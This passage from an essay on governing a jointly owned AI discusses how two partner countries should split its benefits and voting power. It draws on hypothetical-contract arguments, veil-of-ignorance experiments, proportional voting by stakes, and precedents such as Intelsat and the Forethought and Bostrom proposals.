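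The partners could also choose different insurance for each of the four histories. After a lucky fit, they can share equally because there is no effort to reward, but they would want a bonus for hard work. The power grid project is worth 200 whether or not the design works, so letting the gamble change their shares would add risk without adding anything to divide. Cautious partners would therefore let A keep its cheaper electricity and hold the project shares at 100 each. Both countries would want a penalty for diversion, because a diverter who only goes back to 100 when caught, and gets more when nobody notices, loses nothing by trying.

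### An agreement that nobody made

All of this concerns what A and B would have agreed to, and A can object that it never actually agreed. Dworkin himself made this objection to Rawls in *The Original Position* (1973), where he called a hypothetical contract "no contract at all". He imagined that on Monday he didn't know the value of a painting he owned and would have sold it for $100. If he learned on Tuesday that it was valuable, no court could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

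A's position looks much like Dworkin's. A would have accepted 100 before the AI strengthened its position, and now it knows it could get more. But Dworkin alone owned the painting and owed the buyer nothing, whereas A and B were already partners, and B had paid for its part in the AI under terms that left this question open. Courts sometimes fill such a gap in a real contract by asking what the parties would have agreed if they had thought of the issue.

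In another of Dworkin's examples, two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, and the other refuses because he holds the better cards. If they had discussed the problem before the deal, he would have agreed to abandon the hand. This imagined agreement helps us see that abandoning the hand is fair, and that he objects only because he is winning. Dworkin doesn't think it binds the player to a promise he never made.

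We should understand B's argument in the same way. A's willingness to share equally at the start is evidence that equal sharing is a reasonable rule, so A should explain why it changed its mind. A has a good explanation if it worked hard in the meantime, because sensible partners would have promised to reward that, but a poor one if all that changed is that it now knows it won. If the actual contract allowed each country to bargain from its current strength, B can't replace that clause with one it wishes they had written.

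The answer also depends on when we imagine them agreeing. If early tests a year after signing had suggested that the AI was good at chemistry, the two countries would have bargained knowing that A was more likely to gain. A would choose that later date. B has a good reason to prefer the date of signing, when it committed its money and data without knowing which of them would gain.

### What people choose and whether they keep to it

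Some evidence suggests that people who choose a rule without knowing their position feel more attached to it later. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Each participant harvested trees from one of four fields, some much richer than others, in a group with three players who were secretly bots. The participant chose a principle for the group's AI assistant, which could either help the players with the poorest fields or maximize the total harvest by helping those with the richest. Some participants knew which field they would have when they chose, and others chose behind a veil of ignorance.

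In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose help for the worst-off, with odds between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high as those of people not behind it. The veil had no significant effect in the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B".

The researchers then randomly assigned people a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off, and had benefited from this in a poor field, moved to a rich one. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen the largest total harvest and then moved to a poor field, 29% and 33% kept theirs, respectively.

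A has had roughly this change of fortune, and the results give B some hope that A would honour a fair rule if it had really chosen one beforehand. They are much weaker evidence that A would honour a rule it never chose but would have chosen. The second choice was also hypothetical, so nobody gave up money by keeping the principle. In the last two studies, the veil had no significant effect on whether people kept it, and in one of those, participants knew that the other players were bots. None of the participants could leave for a better alternative, and their advantages came from the fields rather than from the AI. Weidinger and colleagues suggest studying cases in which one party appears to own the AI.

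Their results also suggest that people choose equality only partly as insurance. In the first study, attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while unprompted references to fairness explained 51.2%. People who mention fairness may partly be describing a choice they have already made, but the difference is large.

No independent team appears to have repeated these studies. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) repeats an older experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, using AI agents in place of people. In the original, 34 groups of five students considered four principles for distributing income: maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average above a guaranteed minimum, or maximize the average while limiting inequality. Weidinger and colleagues summarize that line of research as finding support for combining a guaranteed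 minimum with a high total. The AI agents' judgements can differ from those of the human groups, and they vary with the underlying model and the language it uses. So if A and B sent AI agents to choose a fair rule for them, the result might depend on which agents they sent.

People's choices behind a veil may differ from their considered views about justice. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021) surveys many experiments and finds that people choose differently behind a veil than when they decide for others as a social planner. People also care a great deal about where differences in income come from. The citizens of A and B may well accept equal shares after a lucky fit and still want to reward hard work. A rule chosen behind a veil could satisfy them, because they can promise a bonus to whichever country works harder without knowing which one it will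 be.

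## A larger benefit and a larger say are different claims

A could also ask for its bonus in votes. Suppose it offers to keep the output split at 100 units each, but asks for 60% of the votes on what the AI works on and what the AI may do. Some of B's officials may like this offer, since B would give up no output this year.

But a contribution that earns A more units may not earn it more votes. Suppose an engineer in a block of flats spends her weekends improving the shared heating system until everybody's bills fall by a third. Her neighbours may well owe her part of the savings, but lowering their bills gives her no better claim to decide how warm their bedrooms should be.

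If A's methods added 40 units to the project, A can ask for some of those units. But extra votes would let A decide what the AI does in B's hospitals and on B's farms, where the results affect other people. To justify that authority, A has to appeal to those people's interests as well as its own achievements.

### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the decision would affect their interests, including their well-being as well as their finances. Feeling strongly about an issue is usually not enough to give someone a stake. Equal votes make sense in a general election because citizens have roughly equal stakes. A town should decide about its own streets because outsiders have little at stake. The same principle leaves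 a person free to choose her own beliefs.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think weighting votes by stakes respects people more than equal votes do, because equal votes let people who barely notice a decision outvote those it hits hard. They also prove a theorem about choices between two options. Each person's situation under each option gets a score, and a gain raises the score more when it goes to someone worse off. If each person's vote is weighted by the difference between their two scores, and people vote for their own interests, the option with the higher total score always wins. This is because each side's votes add up to how much higher its members' scores would be under the option they prefer.

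Suppose the AI can spend next year on chemistry or on farming:

| | Chemistry | Farming | Stake in units | Stake with logarithmic scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A receives | 140 | 130 | 10 | 0.074 |
| B receives | 60 | 67 | 7 | 0.110 |

If stakes are measured in units, A has more at stake, so the AI works on chemistry. If they are measured in logarithmic scores, B's stake is about 50% larger than A's, so the AI works on farming, even though farming produces three fewer units than chemistry.

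Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that two voters can divide power in only three ways: all to one, all to the other, or equally. Under majority rule, the 60% of the votes that A requested would therefore give A all of the power. If A and B follow the proportionality principle, control has to pass between them from one decision to the next.

Weights in the AI's objective can divide influence more finely. But a vote shows only which option a party prefers, so its weight has to reflect how much the choice matters to that party. A utility function on a common scale already shows both the preference and how much it matters. An AI that added up the logarithmic scores in the table without weighting them would choose farming, as the weighted vote does. Multiplying each score by its owner's stake would count the stakes twice, so A can't use this principle to demand a higher w₁, even when it has more at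 stake.

### Does the stronger principal have more at stake?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes separately for each pair of options, so becoming stronger can raise a principal's stake in one decision and lower it in another. With equal shares, A would lose 10 units and B would lose 80 if the project shut down, so B has eight-ninths of the total stake in that decision. If A's factories run on the AI, A has much more at stake than B in an update that might break the AI's chemistry tools. B has the most at stake in whether the AI may help plan a blockade of B. The stronger principal probably has less at stake in decisions that could end the partnership, because it has more to fall back on.

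A's ability to leave is a poor reason to give A extra votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey include threats and bribes among the illegitimate kinds of influence that institutions should prevent or offset. They accept some uses of exit, such as a customer putting pressure on a shop by switching to another. In a small group such as a married couple, they think the option to leave can improve discussion but cannot replace it. They suggest that easier divorce improved negotiations within couples, especially for women, who often had less than their proportional share of power. Two principals resemble a couple more than a market, so this reasoning favours making it easier for B to leave.

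A might also appeal to its expertise, since its engineers have spent years learning how the system works. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes for a similar reason. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject his scheme because technical knowledge does not give anyone a right to represent other people's interests. They accept that experts may gain influence by persuading others, and they suggest a possible exception when people all want the same thing and differ only in what they know. Both countries presumably want the AI to remain under human control, so it could be sensible to give A's engineers more weight in judging a worrying test result, but that would not justify giving them more say in choosing the AI's aims.

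In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) accept that votes should be proportional to stakes but object to giving extra weight to people who are worse off. People disagree about what justice requires, and this adjustment builds one answer into the voting system before anybody has voted. The objection is serious for A and B because the logarithmic scores gave B control of the choice between chemistry and farming, and A never agreed to use them.

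Angell and Huseby also think the adjustment could give a badly off person who is barely affected more weight than someone whose life plans depend on the result. This is less convincing, because the formula in the theorem gives almost no weight to anyone whose situation would barely change.

Without the adjustment, rich people might seem to have more at stake simply because they own more. Angell and Huseby reply that money is a poor measure of how much a decision affects someone's life. A few poor people who may lose a site essential to their way of life can have more at stake than a billionaire with a large investment. So the size of A's chemical industry doesn't by itself show that A has more at stake.

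Stakes are also hard to measure, and each country has a reason to exaggerate its own. Angell and Huseby discuss an alternative from Goodin and Tanasoca, who would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. If A and B each had 100 votes a year, A could cast 70 to protect its chemistry tools and B could cast 70 to restrict military uses, and neither would have to prove its stake. Angell and Huseby object that this equalizes voting power for its own sake, even when it leaves some people with less control over their own lives. The objection seems less serious for two partners who face the same list of decisions about one AI.

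### Should those who pay more decide more?

The opposing view is that those who supply the money and take the risk should make the decisions, as shareholders do in a company. This view is quite strong for decisions about spending. Suppose a new training run costs 30 units and would bring each country 12. If A pays 24 and B pays 6, B gains 6 while A loses 12. If B could decide alone, it would order a run that costs more than it produces. Giving A extra votes on spending would prevent this. A may also refuse to finance projects it can't control.

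However, A gained its 90 by using the AI, not by supplying more to it. If the partners have always shared the costs equally, this view still gives them equal votes. A could use its new wealth to pay for the next data centre and then claim more votes as the larger investor. B could object that A was using money from the shared AI to buy control of it, especially if B never had a chance to match the investment.

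It is also unclear what it means to risk more. If A invests 30 of its 90 units and B invests 10 of its 20, A risks more units, but B risks a larger fraction of what it has. An ordinary shareholder can lose only the investment, whereas people affected by the AI could lose their jobs or their safety.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat shareholder votes as a familiar example of unequal votes for unequal stakes. But they also name the capitalist firm as one of the main places where people have too little democratic power, and they point out that workers often lose a lot by quitting. For the same reason, A's investment better supports a larger say over the project's budget than over what the AI does to B.

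### How a lead can grow

A larger say should be considered separately from a larger benefit because it can affect every later bargain. When the partners split the surplus equally, each gets its walk-away value plus the same amount, so the gap between their payoffs equals the gap between their walk-away values. In the example both gaps are 70, whatever the project is worth.

Suppose old advantages wear out before the next negotiation, and each unit of the payoff gap creates k units of the next walk-away gap. If the project stays at 200 and B's walk-away value at 20, the value of k determines whether A's lead lasts:

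| Negotiation | A's lead if k = 0.5 | B receives | A's lead if k = 1.2 | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 65 | 70 | 65 |
| Second | 35 | 82.5 | 84 | 58 |
| Third | 17.5 | 91.3 | 100.8 | 49.6 |

When k is below 1, the partners return towards equal shares without changing the rule. When k is above 1, each agreement makes the next one worse for B. At 1.2, B gets only about 27 in the fifth negotiation. By the sixth, A could get about 194 alone, and the partners would do better to part. (In the earlier example of six fair deals, A's lead grew by half each time, as it would with a k of 1.5.)

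The value of k depends on how the partners use their benefits. Suppose a unit spent on medicines or shorter working hours adds nothing to a country's walk-away value, while a unit spent on factories or a private AI adds two. If both countries spend a quarter of their benefits on factories or a private AI, k is 0.5. If they spend 60% on them, k is 1.2.

A country that controls the AI's aims can influence these choices for both partners. Suppose each country receives 100 units, but A has the AI make A more independent. If 30 of A's units and only 10 of B's go into building bargaining power, A's walk-away value rises by 60 and B's by 20. A leads by 40 even though the countries received equal benefits. By contrast, a country that received 135 units but had only an equal say would see its lead shrink as long as k stayed at 0.5.

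States face a similar problem when they negotiate over a mountain pass or a fortress, because whoever gets it may be stronger in the next dispute. Fearon (1996) names this problem in his title, *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, which also describes a vote on an AI's aims.

B might still sell some of its say if A offered enough. If the sale raised k from 0.5 to 1.2, B's total over the three negotiations in the table would fall from 238.8 to 172.6. B would need about 22 extra units per negotiation to break even, if we ignore the effect of those payments on A's lead. B would also be much weaker if it later wanted to buy its votes back.

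However, benefits can't be completely separated from say. If A takes its larger share as computing time, it can use that time to become more independent, even if it gains no votes. The partners could give A part of its bonus as medicines or other finished products, or limit what either country may do with its computing time. These measures would slow the growth of A's lead but probably wouldn't stop it, since a country that receives free medicines can spend the money it saves on factories.

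### Intelsat's limits on the largest user

Intelsat gave members votes in proportion to how much they used the shared satellites. Use is a reasonable, if rough, measure of stakes, because a heavy user loses more when the system fails. But the measure can favour whoever defines use. The initial estimates of use included domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, and Forethought notes that calls to places like Hawaii and Puerto Rico increased the American share.

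The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5% from other members, so at least some European members had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans alone could delay such decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

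Under the later cap of 40%, the United States could receive more service without gaining more votes. The cap helps prevent a growing member from using its benefits to gain control and then using that control to grow further, although strict proportionality might count against it because a heavy user's stake keeps growing above 40%.

A and B can't copy the cap directly, because two partners can't both hold less than half of the votes. They could get similar protection by requiring both countries to approve any change to the AI's aims, while letting the larger user settle minor questions about service.

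### What the next negotiation would count

In its 2026 proposal for AGI, Forethought ties votes to equity. The United States, with 52%, could make most decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members. These decisions include when to deploy a model and what limits to place on the AI's aims, such as a rule that it must not be loyal to any single country or person.

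Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the proposal would give other countries meaningful influence over only a few decisions, while the United States ran the project from day to day. The compounding example supports including the AI's aims among those decisions. The example also suggests protecting large allocations of computing time, which could strengthen one member without formally changing the AI's aims.

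The two-thirds rule may protect the other members less than it seems to. The United States and the other founding members would together hold 67% of the equity, just above two-thirds. Companies could buy some of the remaining shares, and Forethought doesn't specify in the draft treaty whether these non-voting shares would still count towards the total. If they didn't, and companies bought the entire 23% on offer, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to reach two-thirds alone. The need for the founding members' separate consent would still restrain it, but Forethought includes that condition only in its summary of the plan, not in the draft treaty.

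Forethought doesn't specify a baseline for negotiating the definitive arrangements, which could come as late as five years after AGI. Much depends on what happens if the members can't agree. If the interim terms continue, the United States keeps its 52% and could block any change, because amendments require two-thirds of the votes. If the interim terms expire, each member falls back on what it could do alone, which AGI may have changed completely by then.

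If the members then reused Forethought's argument for the 52%, that the United States would probably dominate anyway, they would be counting any power the United States had gained from the project. In the numerical example, this raises A's units from 100 to 135. The members could avoid this by agreeing at the start to use their original walk-away values and to specify rewards for later contributions.

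Intelsat's members settled more of this in advance. Their interim agreements required the definitive ones to preserve a single global system, protect members' investments and let every member contribute to policy. They also expected American dominance to decline, which made the promise of a later negotiation valuable to the Europeans. Forethought recognizes that if American dominance in AI grows instead, the United States may be less willing to give up influence later. The other members of a shared AI project would then enter the later negotiation weaker than before.

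### Selling shares in the AI

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) comes closer to giving control to those who pay. It proposes letting people, companies and governments around the world buy shares in one or more companies developing AGI. Shareholders would not have complete control, because the host government would still regulate the companies and could block unsafe products.

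Bostrom partly separates profit from votes by suggesting several classes of share. In his illustration, every class pays out profits, but a share carries one, ten or a thousand votes depending on its class. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The others might go only to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI, and founders or other key parties could receive the thousand-vote shares.

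This arrangement can spread benefits widely while giving a few owners much of the say. Suppose a company issues a million shares with one vote each and a thousand shares with a thousand votes each. If every share pays the same, the owners of the thousand shares receive about 0.1% of the profits and cast half of the votes. Bostrom would ideally distribute both profits and votes widely. He also suggests limiting any one country to perhaps 20% of the shares. Like Intelsat's cap, this would limit how far a country could use its profits to buy more control.

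He argues that this would be fairer than a project owned by the United States alone, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. To compare them, he uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to nearly 1 (one person has everything). He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for a national project, even if all Americans shared equally in it.

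Both figures are extremely high, and neither reflects how much people have at stake. Someone with no savings may have as much to lose from AGI as a rich investor but could not buy a vote. Bostrom acknowledges this inequality and suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for poorer people. He adds that the poor might have even less influence under the realistic alternatives.

His proposal also leaves the terms of a later bargain open. He intends it mainly for the period before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and expects that governance may need fundamental changes once superintelligence arrives. He also noted in 2025 that no international organization was running a frontier AGI project. The main precedents for deciding how much say each party gets therefore came from satellites and ordinary companies.

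One of his safeguards would give countries the power to stop an AI but not to direct it. Each of several countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signal to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough signals arrived. Any two-thirds of the countries could stop the data centres together, but no country could do so alone.

With only two principals, each would need its own veto. B could use its veto to stop A from turning the AI against B, even if A received more of the output. But B could also threaten to shut down the project unless A gave it another 30 units. To prevent that, the partners could limit the veto to changes in the AI's aims and uses that would seriously harm one of them, so that it wouldn't cover the division of benefits.
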